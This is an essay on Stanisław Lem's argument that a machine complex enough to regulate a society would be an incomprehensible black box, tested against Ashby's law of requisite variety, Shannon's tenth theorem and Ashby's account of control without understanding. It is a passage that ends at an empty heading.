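# Lem's argument that a machine complex enough to regulate society would be beyond its builders' understanding

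## Regulators, variety and black boxes

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem argued in *Summa Technologiae* (1964) that only a very complex regulator can cope with a system as complex as a society. He held that such a regulator would be a black box. People could see its inputs and outputs, but nobody, including its designers, would know how it turned one into the other. The argument belongs to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Its first premise closely resembles the law of requisite variety, a theorem that the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956.

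Lem (1921–2006), best known to English readers for the novel *Solaris*, makes the argument in his nonfiction book *Summa Technologiae*. The title is a pastiche of Thomas Aquinas's *Summa Theologiae*, and the subjects range from the evolution of technology and the search for civilisations in space to virtual reality and the redesign of the human body. Joanna Zylinska, whose English translation appeared in 2013, describes it as a treatise on futurology, technology and science with cybernetics as its framework. The passages on regulators, in the fourth chapter, "Intelectronics", are thought experiments full of irony and asides, and Lem never sets out the claim as a single theorem. He presents the first half as something the reader already knows: "only a very complex regulator will cope with a very complex system". The second half comes some pages later, about a machine in charge of a whole economy: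 "No one knows its algorithm—and no one can know it." Whether the first half supports the second depends a good deal on how the terms are defined.

### The basic terms

A thermostat that keeps a laboratory water-bath between 36 and 37°C is about the simplest regulator there is. It switches a heater on and off so that a cold draught, a splash of cold water or a cold flask in the bath doesn't push the temperature out of that range. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) uses this example to define three terms. An *essential variable*, here the temperature, is a quantity that must stay within limits for the system to count as doing well. *Disturbances*, such as the draught and the splash, are events that would push the outcome out of its limits if nothing responded. The *regulator*, here the thermostat, is whatever acts to keep the outcome within those limits despite disturbances.

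An automatic pilot has three essential variables, the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll, which it must control despite gusts of wind and passengers walking about. A cyclist has mainly one, the angle from the vertical. For a living thing, survival means keeping the essential variables within certain limits. In Ashby's example, a mouse attacked by a cat can lose an ear and survive, but it can't survive being torn into four pieces. For a society, the choice of essential variables is much less obvious, and the theory doesn't help with it. Ashby assumes throughout that somebody has already decided, on other grounds, which variables matter and what limits are acceptable, and asks only how to keep the variables within those limits.

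A tortoise's shell protects it passively from many different bites and blows, without a separate response to each, whereas a fencer without armour has to see every thrust coming and parry it. Both defences keep the essential variables in range, but only the fencer needs information about the disturbance, and Ashby's law concerns this active kind of regulation. A good regulator stops information about the disturbances from reaching the essential variables. Passengers on a well-flown aircraft, for example, cannot tell whether the air outside is gusty, and someone in a properly air-conditioned room with the blinds down cannot tell what the weather is like.

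A *homeostat* is a system that changes its own behaviour to keep its essential variables in range. A person using an unfamiliar shower with unmarked taps behaves like one, trying settings until the water is bearable. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* briefly describes a homeostat that Ashby built. Four needles act on one another through electrical connections. A two-position relay and four 25-position switches alter those connections, which gives 2 × 25⁴, or 781,250, possible settings. The switches keep moving until the needles come to rest near the centre. Lem uses the word more freely. One of his homeostats, based on a proposal by the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer, is a steel mill with a controlling "brain" that would reorganise the mill if ore ran short or demand fell. Another is an aquarium of single-celled animals that have swallowed iron powder and move when a magnetic field changes.

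A *black box* is a device that people know only by its inputs and outputs. The phrase comes from electrical engineering, where an engineer might be given a sealed box with terminals and try to work out what was inside by applying voltages to some terminals and reading the results at others. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* describes a secret bomb-sight that went wrong, so that someone had to decide whether it was worth sending back for repair without opening it. A child learning to open a door also works without seeing the mechanism between handle and latch. In these cases only a particular observer is ignorant, and a locksmith would know how the child's door works. Lem makes the stronger claim that even the people who built the machine do not know how it works. He uses the comparison of a man jumping over a ditch, whose brain does all the necessary mathematics although the man could not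 write down a line of it.

### The law and its proof

*Variety* is the number of distinguishable states or options in a set. It is often easier to give it as a base-2 logarithm, in bits, because the varieties of combined sets can then be added instead of multiplied. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* gives the example of a farmer who can tell eight breeds of chick apart (3 bits) but not their sex, and his wife, who can tell only their sex (1 bit). Together they can sort chicks into sixteen classes (4 bits). Variety also depends on the observer. A semaphore with two arms, each with eight positions, can make 64 signals, but an observer too far away to tell one arm from the other can distinguish only 36.

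Ashby derives the law from a game between two players. The disturber picks a row of a table. The regulator sees the row and picks a column, and the letter where the two cross is the outcome. The regulator wins if that letter is acceptable. The table determines which outcomes the regulator can force. In Ashby's first example, the table has three rows and three columns, and each row contains the letters a, b and c, so the regulator can force any of the three. In the next, the regulator can always get an a, sometimes a b, and never a c.

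To reach a general result, Ashby requires that no column contain the same outcome twice. If a column repeated an outcome, one response would serve for two disturbances and the regulator could ignore the difference between them. The condition leaves only games in which the regulator must change its response whenever the disturbance changes.

Under that condition, a table with r rows and c columns leaves at least r/c different outcomes, whatever moves the regulator chooses. Each outcome occurs at most once in each column, so it can be the result for at most c disturbances. Covering all r rows therefore requires at least r/c different outcomes.

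A table with six disturbances and three responses is enough to see this at work.

| Disturbance | Response X | Response Y | Response Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | e |
| 2 | c | a | f |
| 3 | d | e | a |
| 4 | b | f | d |
| 5 | e | b | c |
| 6 | f | d | b |

A regulator that can only do X gets six different outcomes from six disturbances, so it regulates nothing. With X and Y, it can reduce the number of outcomes to three. With all three responses, it can produce outcome a by meeting disturbance 1 with X, 2 with Y and 3 with Z. No response to disturbances 4, 5 or 6 produces a, but the regulator can produce b each time. That leaves two outcomes, the minimum the formula allows (6/3 = 2). If only a is acceptable, the regulator fails against half the disturbances. It would need at least six responses to produce a against all six.

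The formula gives a minimum number of outcomes, which the regulator may not be able to reach. Ashby's illustration has nine rows and three columns, so at least three outcomes must remain, but because of the way its letters are arranged, even perfect play leaves five.

Ashby admits that this is obvious in small cases. A press photographer whose twenty subjects differ in distance and light needs a camera with at least twenty settings to make every negative equally sharp and dense. Gershenson (2014), in *Requisite Variety, Autopoiesis, and Self-organization*, gives the industrial example of a robot that installs four types of screw and must therefore distinguish four situations and act accordingly in each. If the factory adds two types, the robot needs enough variety for six.

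### The law in bits

With logarithms in place of counts, division becomes subtraction, and the law takes its best-known form:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(regulator)

In the table above, six disturbances come to 2.58 bits and three responses to 1.58 bits, which leaves 1 bit, or two outcomes. Ashby summarized the result as "only variety can destroy variety." If the disturbances have 10 bits of variety (1,024 different disturbances) and the outcomes must stay within 2 bits (four acceptable states), the regulator needs at least 8 bits of variety, or 256 different responses. Each further bit of disturbance doubles the number of responses needed.

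The condition on the columns deserves a second look, because the world often breaks it in the regulator's favour. A well-insulated bath hardly cools in a draught, so "draught" and "no draught" lead to the same temperature with the same setting of the heater. Ashby allows for this by supposing that each outcome occurs k times in a column instead of once, and the floor then drops by log k:

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − log k − V(regulator)

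Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online reference work on cybernetics, calls the same correction buffering. With k = 2, a regulator with three responses to six disturbances may be able to hold the result to a single outcome. The variety a regulator needs depends on how much of the disturbance its surroundings already absorb, and on any *constraint*, a regularity that makes the real variety of the disturbances smaller than it first seems.

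Plain counting also ignores frequency, so a flood that comes once a century counts the same as a shower that comes every afternoon. Claude Shannon, the American mathematician who founded information theory, had a measure that takes frequency into account. His entropy, H, is the sum of −p log p over all the possibilities, where p is the probability of each. H equals the variety, log n, when all n possibilities are equally likely, and is lower otherwise. British traffic lights show four combinations, so their variety is 2 bits. If two of the combinations last 25 seconds each and the other two last 5 seconds each, the entropy is 1.63 bits on Ashby's rounded figures.

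Write D for the disturbance, R for the response and E for the outcome in the essential variables. The law then becomes

H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R given D) − H(R)

The proof starts from the condition on the columns, which in these terms means that, for a fixed response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance: H(E given R) ≥ H(D given R). The joint uncertainty of disturbance and response equals both H(D) + H(R given D) and H(R) + H(D given R). By the condition, the second sum is at most H(R) + H(E given R), which is the joint uncertainty of response and outcome and so never exceeds H(R) + H(E). Therefore H(D) + H(R given D) ≤ H(R) + H(E), and subtracting H(R) from both sides gives the law.

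The middle term, H(R given D), is the amount by which the response still varies when the disturbance does not. It is zero for a regulator that always meets the same disturbance in the same way, and the formula then reduces to H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R), the counterpart of the simple one. Variety in the responses lowers the limit only to the extent that it follows the disturbance. A regulator that chose among 256 responses by drawing lots, for example, would have 8 bits of H(R) and 8 bits of H(R given D). The two cancel, and the lower limit on the outcomes is as high as if the regulator had done nothing.

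### Shannon's correction channel

A regulator of this kind has to take in information about disturbances before it can act on them, so Ashby restates the law: a thing's capacity as a regulator cannot exceed its capacity as a channel of communication. In one of the book's exercises, a general faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. He receives intelligence through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day at 2 bits a letter. Together they can send him 576,000 bits a day, less than 6 per cent of the ten million he needs, so he cannot achieve complete regulation however talented he is. His orders are limited further, to 360,000 bits a day, because he dictates them at 500 bits a minute for twelve hours.

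Shannon had already proved something very similar about noisy messages. Ashby (1991), in *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*, the reprint of a 1958 paper, explains that he noticed the connection only after he had found the law. Shannon's tenth theorem supposes that a message arrives over a noisy line and that a second line, the correction channel, carries the data for correcting it. According to the wording reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Shannon's Tenth Theorem*, if the correction channel can carry as much information as the receiver still lacks about the original message, some encoding of the corrections will remove all but an arbitrarily small fraction of the errors, but no encoding will do so if the channel can carry less.

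This theorem becomes Ashby's law when "disturbance" replaces "noise" and "regulator" replaces "correction channel". The message is then the constant value at which somebody wants to hold the essential variable, so its entropy is zero. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Tenth Theorem of Information Theory* reprints a definition in which the social scientist Klaus Krippendorff calls the theorem an isomorph of the law, meaning that the two have the same form.

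Ashby's law most resembles Shannon's theorem in what it rules out. Shannon's theorem also guarantees that enough capacity will suffice if the encoding is good enough, whereas a regulator with enough variety may still fail to reduce outcomes to the minimum the law allows, as in Ashby's table of nine rows. Entropy also depends on assumptions that telephone engineers can usually meet and others often cannot. The list of possibilities must be complete, with probabilities that add up to one, and the source must have run long enough to settle into stable frequencies. Ashby wanted these points checked in detail before anyone applied Shannon's results to living things. A society seems to need the check even more, because it keeps producing kinds of trouble that nobody had listed.

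### Size, intelligence and understanding

The law "owes nothing to experiment", in Ashby's phrase. It concerns the ways letters can be arranged in a rectangular table, so no new device will overturn it, just as no new device will arrange three objects in a square. To apply the law to a real case, somebody has to show what the rows, columns and outcomes are. The law also applies when these are complex. A single disturbance may have many parts, like the whole pattern of trains that reach a signalman's section at once, and the signalman's response may be an equally elaborate pattern of signals and points.

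Deciding what counts as the regulator is harder. Ashby's one political example is Hitler, whose control over Germany was commonly called total. Ashby writes that, by the law of requisite variety, this control amounted as regulation to one man-power and no more. He adds that the future must test whether this is true and that the claim's chief virtue for now is its exactness. One could reply, using the same arithmetic, that the regulator was the whole apparatus of party and state, which had far more variety than Hitler alone.

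None of the formulas has a term for a machine's size, its intelligence, or anyone's understanding of it. The photographer's camera needs twenty settings but no intelligence. A printed list of 1,024 disturbances, with the right response beside each, could serve as a regulator with 10 bits of variety, and a clerk could check it line by line. The homeostat has 781,250 settings, yet Ashby could explain its principle in a page. He did hold that people can control things they do not understand, and he and Roger Conant later proved a theorem about regulators as models of what they regulate, but neither idea is part of the law of requisite variety.

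Lem's premise, moreover, is about complexity, which is a different quantity from variety, though later writers have often treated them as the same. Gershenson reports that the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam uses variety as a synonym of complexity and so arrives at a "law of requisite complexity", under which an efficient controller must be at least as complex as the thing it controls. This is much closer to Lem's sentence than anything Ashby proved. Ashby's law compares responses with disturbances and doesn't consider the number of parts in the regulated system. Nor do complexity and variety always rise together. By Gershenson's measure, complexity is lowest in perfect order and in perfect chaos, while entropy is highest in chaos. A stream of random disturbances would therefore have the greatest possible variety but almost no complexity, so a regulator would need the most variety under Ashby's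 law but the least complexity under the law of requisite complexity. Ashby's proof doesn't rule out that people could understand a machine they had built with all the variety needed to regulate a society. Lem's reasons for thinking otherwise concern how people would come to build it.

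## Lem's argument step by step

### More science than scientists

The chapter in which Lem introduces his regulators opens with a count of scientific journals. Their number had doubled every fifteen years since the seventeenth century and had reached about 100,000 by the early 1960s. He expected a million by 2000 if the pace held, although doubling every fifteen years would give only about half that. The number of scientists was also growing exponentially, at a rate that would make everyone on Earth a scientist in about fifty years. After that, one person would have to do the work of several. One of Lem's sources is *Science since Babylon*, by the historian of science Derek de Solla Price.

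He then restates the problem in terms of information theory. Science is a channel through which a civilisation learns about the world, and the number of scientists sets how much the channel can carry. More scientists produce more information, which in turn requires more scientists. Because the supply of people is finite, the channel must eventually stop widening while the information keeps coming. Lem calls this the "information barrier", or the "megabyte bomb", and puts it thirty to seventy years away. By his figures, returns were already falling. The number of scientists doubled every ten years and the number of discoveries every thirty, so an eightfold increase in scientists only doubled the discoveries.

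A civilisation cannot escape the crisis by researching only what matters most, because nobody knows in advance what that is. Lem compares science to a lottery with a million tickets and a thousand prizes, in which only buying every ticket guarantees all the prizes and buying half may win none. He treats the crisis as a game between civilisation and nature. If a civilisation loses, it narrows its research to a few fields and becomes vulnerable everywhere else. If it draws, it shuts itself inside an artificial world it has built. To win, it must find a way to handle any amount of information. Lem thinks that adding large numbers of artificial scientists would only postpone the crisis, because their number cannot grow for ever either. Winning would take either machines that soon surpass human scientists or a technique he calls "information farming", which would extract knowledge from nature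 without any brain, human or electronic.

Machines cleverer than people are therefore one of several possible solutions, and Lem expects only information farming to succeed completely. The shortage of scientists explains why people would want such machines, but it does not show that anyone has to build them.

### Building something cleverer than oneself

Ashby had already proposed a machine of this kind, the *intelligence amplifier*, which would multiply people's ability to solve problems. Lem reckons that if it multiplied intelligence by as much as industrial machinery multiplies a worker's strength, roughly a hundredfold, its IQ would be 10,000. The figure is hard to take literally, since IQ tests rank people against one another, but it illustrates a real problem, which is that the designer has to build a machine that is "cleverer than him".

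The usual method, in which the designer writes out a plan of action for the machine to follow, will not work because the plan limits how intelligent the machine can be. Lem says that getting beyond those limits looks as hopeless as lifting oneself by one's own hair with a hundred-kilo weight tied to one's feet. He thinks this paradox is an illusion, which arises only if the designer must have a mathematical theory of the machine before building it.

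As it stands, the claim about programs is too broad. A machine whose program specifies every answer can't go beyond what its programmer knew, but a program can instead specify only a method for finding answers. Lem describes such a case towards the end of the chapter. Perceptrons, early image-recognising machines with randomly connected parts, learned to tell letters and digits apart through a process controlled by "a relatively simple algorithm". Somebody wrote that algorithm in advance and understood it completely, but did not specify what the machine would become able to do. Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, reads the passage as anticipating today's neural networks. The passage also suggests a narrower version of Lem's claim, that nobody can write out in advance the solutions that a machine cleverer than themselves will find. The rest of his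 argument needs only this narrower version.

To avoid the paradox, Lem treats the amplifier as a black box. He writes that people have no detailed knowledge of its inner design and adds, "We may not even need it." He concedes that this may sound like "something from the theater of the absurd" and offers two examples to make it more believable.

### The ciliates and the jumper

Lem's first example is the aquarium of iron-fed ciliates, animals that swim by beating tiny hairs, in a magnetic field. Changes in the field's strength are the input, and the ciliates' behaviour is the output. No engineer could draw a construction diagram of even one ciliate, yet somebody has built a larger system out of them, with its own inputs, outputs and laws. Lem also mentions chemical versions, in which an electric current through a mixed solution can make substances settle out. This changes how well the solution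 conducts and so can amplify the signal.

Lem says of the ciliates, "It has been done!" He probably had in mind some of Stafford Beer's experiments. According to *Cybernetic dreams*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, Beer tried to get *Daphnia* from a local pond to swallow iron filings so that he could connect with them through magnetic fields. *Daphnia* are water fleas, which are crustaceans, not ciliates. He also tried using light to connect with a population of *Euglena*, a single-celled organism. Each time, he had trouble devising the inputs and outputs, which Lem presents as working. Lem does admit that nobody knew what to use the ciliates for, that such trials had led to no breakthrough, and that many cyberneticists disliked the whole approach.

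Even a tank that worked perfectly would not be a regulator in Ashby's sense, because it has no essential variable and nothing in the set-up makes the ciliates respond to a disturbance in a way that helps. The example supports the point that people can join up parts they do not understand, but it is no evidence that they can get such parts to do a difficult job.

Lem compares engineers to men who want to jump over a ditch. An ordinary engineer is like a man who refuses to jump until he has measured the local force of gravity and the strength of his muscles, and has mastered the mechanics of his own movements and the control processes in his cerebellum. The cybernetic engineer just jumps, and if he lands on the other side, he has solved the problem. The mathematics in the jumper's brain consists of nerve impulses and chemical reactions. Different parts of the brain write formulas, so someone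 would have to translate this mathematics into symbols to write it down. Lem wants an amplifier that turns inputs into correct outputs without that translation, as "naïvely" as the jumper's nerves do. Neither the machine nor its constructor nor anyone else would know how it did this.

The example of the jumper shows that being able to do something and being able to say how are separate abilities. But the jumper only uses his brain and did not build it, and the argument depends on the builder's ignorance.

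### Knowledge that passes out of society

According to Lem, people once understood both the purpose and the workings of tools such as the hammer and the bow, but the division of labour split this knowledge up. In an industrial society, some people operate devices, some use them, like lift passengers or television viewers, and others understand their design. No one person understands every device the civilisation has, but society as a whole does, because its members' partial knowledge is complete when combined. Lem calls the separation of such knowledge from social consciousness *alienation*. He expects cybernetics to take it further, since it can in theory produce things whose structure nobody will understand.

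Lem presents the move from bows to lifts to devices that nobody understands as a single process, but the two changes are quite different. When lifts follow bows, knowledge of how the device works only passes from users to specialists, and a passenger stuck between floors can call an engineer. There is no one to call about a device that nobody has ever understood. Majewski (2018), in *Between an Animal and a Machine*, a study of Lem's nonfiction, suggests that computers and smartphones are nearly black boxes in Lem's sense, as only specialists understand them. But by Lem's own account, devices that specialists understand belong in the same category as the lift.

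A black box might regulate production, transport or the treatment of an illness. Those of the early 1960s were simple enough for an engineer to know the mathematical function that links their inputs to their outputs. Lem foresees a time when designers will build black boxes that regulate such processes although nobody, including the designers, knows the function. He says this will be mainly because nobody will need the function, rather than because it will be "impossible to find out".

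Lem introduces the point with a centipede from a children's rhyme by the Polish writer Jan Brzechwa. Somebody asks the centipede how it remembers which leg to lift after the eighty-ninth. It thinks the question over, cannot find the answer, and starves because it can no longer walk. Lem thinks that what people need to know about a black box is usually as simple as "centipedes walk" or "cats catch mice". The rhyme's moral, that too much reflection is harmful, is a little off the point. The centipede doesn't know how it works, but a zoologist who found out would do it no harm.

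### Systems without an algorithm

Lem describes an engineer as building everything twice, once on paper and once in steel or concrete. He calls the paper version an *algorithm*, a repeatable step-by-step prescription that anticipates everything. Lem knows he is stretching a mathematical term, since a bridge, unlike a proof, can collapse under a load its designer did not consider. Apart from such oversights, anyone who has the algorithm for a process can follow the process through all its stages.

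Lem argues that nobody can have this kind of knowledge about society, the brain or the "very large black boxes" of the future, because such systems have no algorithm. He grants that each of them acts in a determined way, so somebody could represent its actions in symbols, but he thinks this "would not mean a lot". An algorithm has to be repeatable and predict what the system will do next, and a society may respond differently when the same situation recurs.

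Lem's own notes to the book contain an answer to this. A Martian watching traffic on Earth sees a Mr Smith, who drives to work every day, turn back halfway. To the Martian this is a random event, but Mr Smith has turned back because he left his briefcase at home. Lem calls the briefcase a "hidden parameter", and he concludes that investigators should trace statistical regularities back to definite causes as far as they can. A society that seems to face the same situation twice may likewise be in two different situations, if only because it remembers the first. If it behaves differently the second time, the reason may be something the observer doesn't know, so the difference doesn't show that there was no cause to find.

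Lem argues that such a thing can be built even if nobody can write down an algorithm for it, because nature has already done it. He imagines describing a human being to an engineer as a device with eight trillion elements, its own energy supply and a hierarchy of regulators, all built from a formula that fits into eight thousandths of a millimetre. The engineer says that this is impossible. The formula is in the head of a sperm cell, although the sperm carries only half of the genetic information. On this view, people are themselves black boxes, because they give their bodies orders without knowing the mechanics and think without knowing how. Natural selection favoured the ability to think because it was useful, but people did not evolve insight into the process because they had no use for it.

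Majewski points out that this explanation fits only those versions of evolutionary theory in which selection keeps only what is beneficial. Lem himself writes elsewhere that evolution produces more than survival requires. He also raises a bigger difficulty, which is time. Nature worked by trial and error for billions of years, and a technological copy of evolution would take at least hundreds of thousands of years. "We do not know an answer to this," he writes, and says that he only wants to pose the problem. Brown describes him as convinced that people would evolve machine intelligence rather than design it. That description fits the last pages of the book, where Lem ranks the language of the chromosomes above human theorising, better than it fits this passage, where he leaves the method open.

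Almost in passing, Lem then states his central premise that "only a very complex regulator will cope with a very complex system". He gives no argument for it, but infers from it that people must look for such regulators wherever they can, in biochemistry, in living cells or in the molecular engineering of solids. He concludes, with some irony, that they are already halfway there, because they know what they want and know that nature has managed it.

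A note to the following chapter explains what Lem means by *complex*. Metal fatigue, corrosion and the expansion of parts make no practical difference to how a clock keeps time, so people can treat the clock as simple. A complex machine is one in which many such quantities can't be ignored. Lem's example is the brain, though even the brain disregards most of what happens inside it and could not act if it had to keep track of its own atoms. The same note restates the premise in terms of the regulator's "variability", which is much closer to the variety in Ashby's law than the main text's complexity is.

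### The premises and the conclusions

Put in order, these pieces make an argument with eight premises and two conclusions.

1. Science is outgrowing the supply of scientists, so people will want machines that surpass them at intellectual work. Lem states this.
2. Nobody can write out in advance the solutions that a machine cleverer than themselves will find. Lem states a broader version, that a program fixes the limits of a machine's intelligence.
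3. People can build and use a thing without a theory of how it works inside. Lem states this.
4. Society is a very complex system, and only a very complex regulator will cope with a very complex system. Lem states this.
5. A regulator complex enough for a society would have to be cleverer than its builders. The reader must supply this.
6. Builders do not find out what they have no need to know. The reader must supply this.

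From these follows the weak conclusion, which Lem states: the people who build a regulator for a society will not know how it works.

7. Very complex systems have no algorithm. Lem states this.
8. If a system has no algorithm, nobody can know how it turns inputs into outputs. The reader must supply this.

Together with premise 4, these give the strong conclusion, which Lem also states: nobody can know how such a regulator works.

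Premise 5 connects the two halves of the chapter. The paradox of the programmer concerns intelligence, while the premise about regulators concerns complexity, and a machine can have a great deal of one without the other. Lem moves between the two without comment. He names the amplifier, the automatic control of factories and a homeostat as complex as a human being as three tasks that had exposed the same weakness in mathematics. He then discusses only the amplifier because, he says, it best shows the designer's difficulty. Near the end of the chapter he comes closer to stating the missing premise when he writes that technical development will require regulators with more variability than a human brain. But teams of people build large machines, and a regulator that surpassed any one brain could still fall short of the team.

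Premise 6 is often true, but it makes the weak conclusion depend on what builders want. Designers who were curious, or legally required to explain their machine, would have a reason to find out how it works, and premises 1 to 5 don't imply that they would fail.

The problem with premise 8 is that predicting a thing is different from understanding it. Nobody can predict where a roulette ball will land, but people understand how the wheel works. Lem partly concedes this later in the chapter, when he allows for an algorithm that is probabilistic throughout and fixes only the range within which each step may fall. Somebody could write down such an algorithm and know it by heart, even if the machine behaved differently on every run. By then he regards it as partly arbitrary whether to call this an "algorithm", like whether to call a virus in crystal form dead. If a probabilistic system can have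 an algorithm, premise 7 needs a better reason than the one he gives.

### Unnecessary to know, or impossible

The two conclusions are quite different, and Lem moves from one to the other within a few pages. In the section called "The Black Box", the designer does not know the inner function because there is no need to. In the next section, about an automated steel mill, Lem writes that "by definition, no one knows about its inner states", including the person who built it. A section later he imagines a *ruling machine* that regulates a whole economy, though he thinks such a machine should not rule. He calls this machine "indescribable" and says that no one can know its algorithm. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with his earlier claims that very complex systems have no algorithm, so there would be none to know, and that somebody could represent their actions in symbols, so they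 would not be indescribable.

A sympathetic reader can partly reconcile the passages. The words "first of all" in the weak version allow for a further reason, and the ruling machine is much larger than the regulators Lem was discussing earlier. It also learns from its own mistakes, which he calls its most important feature. Any description of a machine that keeps changing itself would soon be out of date, which might be why nobody could know how it works. But Lem does not draw this inference himself. He mentions the learning to explain why the machine would not be all-knowing from the start.

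Nearly all of Lem's examples support only the weak version. The centipede and the jumper get by without knowledge that a scientist might one day have. Lem writes that people "still do not know" exactly how the brain works, and that if they come to need the knowledge that evolution left out, "we must gain it ourselves". This would be odd advice if nobody could gain that knowledge. On the weak version, people don't understand a regulator because of cost and priorities, and a society that wanted an explanation could pay for the research, whereas on the strong version the research could not produce one.

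Later readers have tended to take Lem's claim in the strong sense. Majewski writes that, for Lem, intelligence amplifiers will "inevitably become incomprehensible" beyond a certain level of complexity, and explains this by their purpose, which is to process more information than people can. Brown writes that Lem thought people should not expect to understand what is more intelligent than they are. But in the passage Brown quotes in support, Lem says only that people lack knowledge of the amplifier's inner design and may not need that knowledge.

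The last section of the chapter, "Doubts and Antinomies", gives better support for the strong reading. There Lem rejects as "unacceptable" the view that people would always be able to follow what a superior machine was doing and why, as children can learn from a teacher the Euclidean geometry they could never have invented. Suppose that a machine produced a theory of society in the form of equations. The theory would have to include a very large number of variables, and its readers would first have to learn the language in which the machine had written it. Reading it might take too long, just as a bacterium would divide hundreds of times while somebody read a transcript of the information in its cell. The equations might also be too long to hold in mind. The machine could simplify them, but each simplification would lose part of the theory and, he fears, would still be too hard. He recalls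 a fairy tale in which a sage brings a king who is hungry for knowledge a library on a herd of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, and finally a few large books in the arms of a slave. Every version is too complicated for the king.

This is an argument for impossibility that does not rely on the doubtful claim that complex systems have no algorithm. Lem may have arrived at it after making the claim it supports. Zylinska's translation follows the fourth Polish edition, of 1974, and the section containing the argument cites a journal from 1966, so Lem must have written at least part of that section after the book first came out.

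It has two limits. First, the reader cannot take in a theory that the machine has produced, which is different from not understanding how the machine works. People could fail to follow a machine's results while knowing how it reached them, as they do with any calculation too long to check by hand. Second, Lem considers only one reader at a time. By his own account of lifts and televisions, a society can understand what none of its members does, so several thousand people who each mastered a part of the theory might together understand it even if it were too large for one mind.

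## The view that control does not need understanding

In 1958, six years before *Summa Technologiae* came out, Ashby argued that some systems are too complex for a scientist to understand, but that people may still be able to control them. He made this argument in the second part of the paper in which he connected his law with Shannon's theorem.

The law of requisite variety applies to people as it does to thermostats, so a person's capacity as a regulator is limited. Ashby defines understanding a system as holding a model *isomorphic* with it, which means that every state of the system has its own counterpart in the model, and the counterparts follow one another as the states do. A scientist who can distinguish fewer states than the system has cannot hold such a model. He must give up on understanding the system, though he may still be able to control it.

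It can be possible to control a system without being able to understand it, because control can require less variety. A box of 100 on-off switches has about 10³⁰ states, and an isomorphic model would need a counterpart for each. If only eight kinds of disturbance matter, and each calls for its own response, a regulator with eight responses can cope with the box. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* similarly argues that large systems are usually hard to regulate because of the variety of the disturbances, and that people blame size because it is easier to see. Over a year, a water-bath might meet a sequence of 400 disturbances, each a draught, a patch of sunshine or a cold object. The number of possible sequences has 191 digits, yet a thermostat with the right three responses can deal with every one, because the same three disturbances keep coming back.

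Control is still difficult. An economist or a psychotherapist who faces more variety than one person can match has to choose which troubles to control and which to neglect. Ashby recommends approaching very large systems with "no extravagant ideas of what is achievable".

His examples in the 1958 paper are operational research and bread-making. Operational research uses scientific methods to improve how things like convoys and production lines are run, and it can do this without a complete account of how they work. Bread-making is the more persuasive example, because the biochemistry of fermenting dough is very complicated, yet people baked good loaves for thousands of years before anybody knew that yeast was alive. But biologists did eventually find out about yeast, so the example shows that bakers could manage without understanding fermentation, but not that it was impossible to understand.

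Ashby also noticed that "the capacity of Man" is ambiguous. It might mean the capacity of one person, a team or a whole society, and a system could exceed one person's capacity but be well within a society's. Extending his conclusion about the scientist to a whole society therefore requires further argument.

### Getting out more than the designer put in

Lem's paradox, that a designer cannot write out a plan for a machine cleverer than himself, seems to apply to Ashby's regulators too, because somebody still has to produce them. The last two chapters of his *An Introduction to Cybernetics* contain an answer.

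Ashby treats designing a machine as selecting it from all the machines that might have been built instead, and he measures the amount of design by how much the selection reduces that variety. If a circuit needs three resistors, each available in seven values, there are 343 possible circuits, and whoever chooses the values supplies 8.4 bits of selection. The count is the same whether or not the designer knows how the circuit works. In what Ashby calls "design in a Black Box", a radio owner with no idea what is inside selects one circuit from several by turning a switch until the radio sounds right.

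Picking one card from a pack of 52 always takes 5.7 bits, so somebody who has supplied 2 bits and then another 3 is still 0.7 bits short. The bits can come from different sources, including chance. In Ashby's example, a husband decides that the new car must cost less than £1,000, his wife narrows the choice to two models, and the last bit comes from a coin she tosses to choose between them.

A machine can also supply selection. Ashby compares this with a crane worked by compressed air, in which a force of one pound on the lever lifts a thousand pounds at the hook. The extra energy comes from the air supply. Similarly, people using an intelligence amplifier would supply a little of the selection by choosing the criterion that a solution must meet, and the machine would supply the rest by running through possible solutions until one met it.

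Krippendorff's dictionary entry *Intelligence Amplification* describes the usual arrangement. One part of the machine generates options, another tests them against a criterion set from outside, and the two exchange information until an option passes. A chess program that works out more moves than its programmer could, remembers which succeeded and chooses faster may come to play better than the programmer, who doesn't need to know all the moves it chooses from.

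Ashby's homeostat already worked like this on a small scale. Pickering (2006), in *The Science of the Unknowable*, a study of Stafford Beer's cybernetics, explains that its switches took their settings from a table of random numbers. The machine tried new settings until its needles stayed within limits that Ashby had set. The four switches alone have 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations of positions, so the machine could in principle supply up to 18.6 bits of selection that Ashby never had to make. In practice it would supply fewer, because more than one combination would work. If one in four did, finding one would take only 2 bits.

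The difficulty with large machines is time. Ashby imagines looking for one atom in the visible universe, which he estimates contains about 10⁷³. Testing them all at a million a second would take more than 10⁵⁷ centuries. Someone who could ask which half of the universe held the atom, and keep halving the remainder once a second, would find it in just over four minutes.

But halving works only if there is a way to test which half contains the right machine. A criterion that only passes or fails a finished machine doesn't show whether a failed one was nearly right. Ashby describes one important case in which the search can go faster. Suppose a machine has 50 inputs, each with 25 possible values, and only one combination is right. There are about 10⁷⁰ combinations. If the machine is *reducible*, meaning that it consists of separate parts with one input each, someone can find the right value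 for each part in turn, in at most 1,250 trials. Ashby thinks reducible systems are extremely common. Turning a page of his book, for example, doesn't change the lighting or move the table. He expects that finding a large regulator in a reasonable time will depend heavily on whether it can be reducible.

Because of this condition, the amplifier supports Lem's argument less than it first appears to. People who can choose a regulator's parts one at a time can also examine them one at a time. Finding a machine this way therefore does not show that it is beyond their understanding, even if they never examine it.

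### Living matter as a controller

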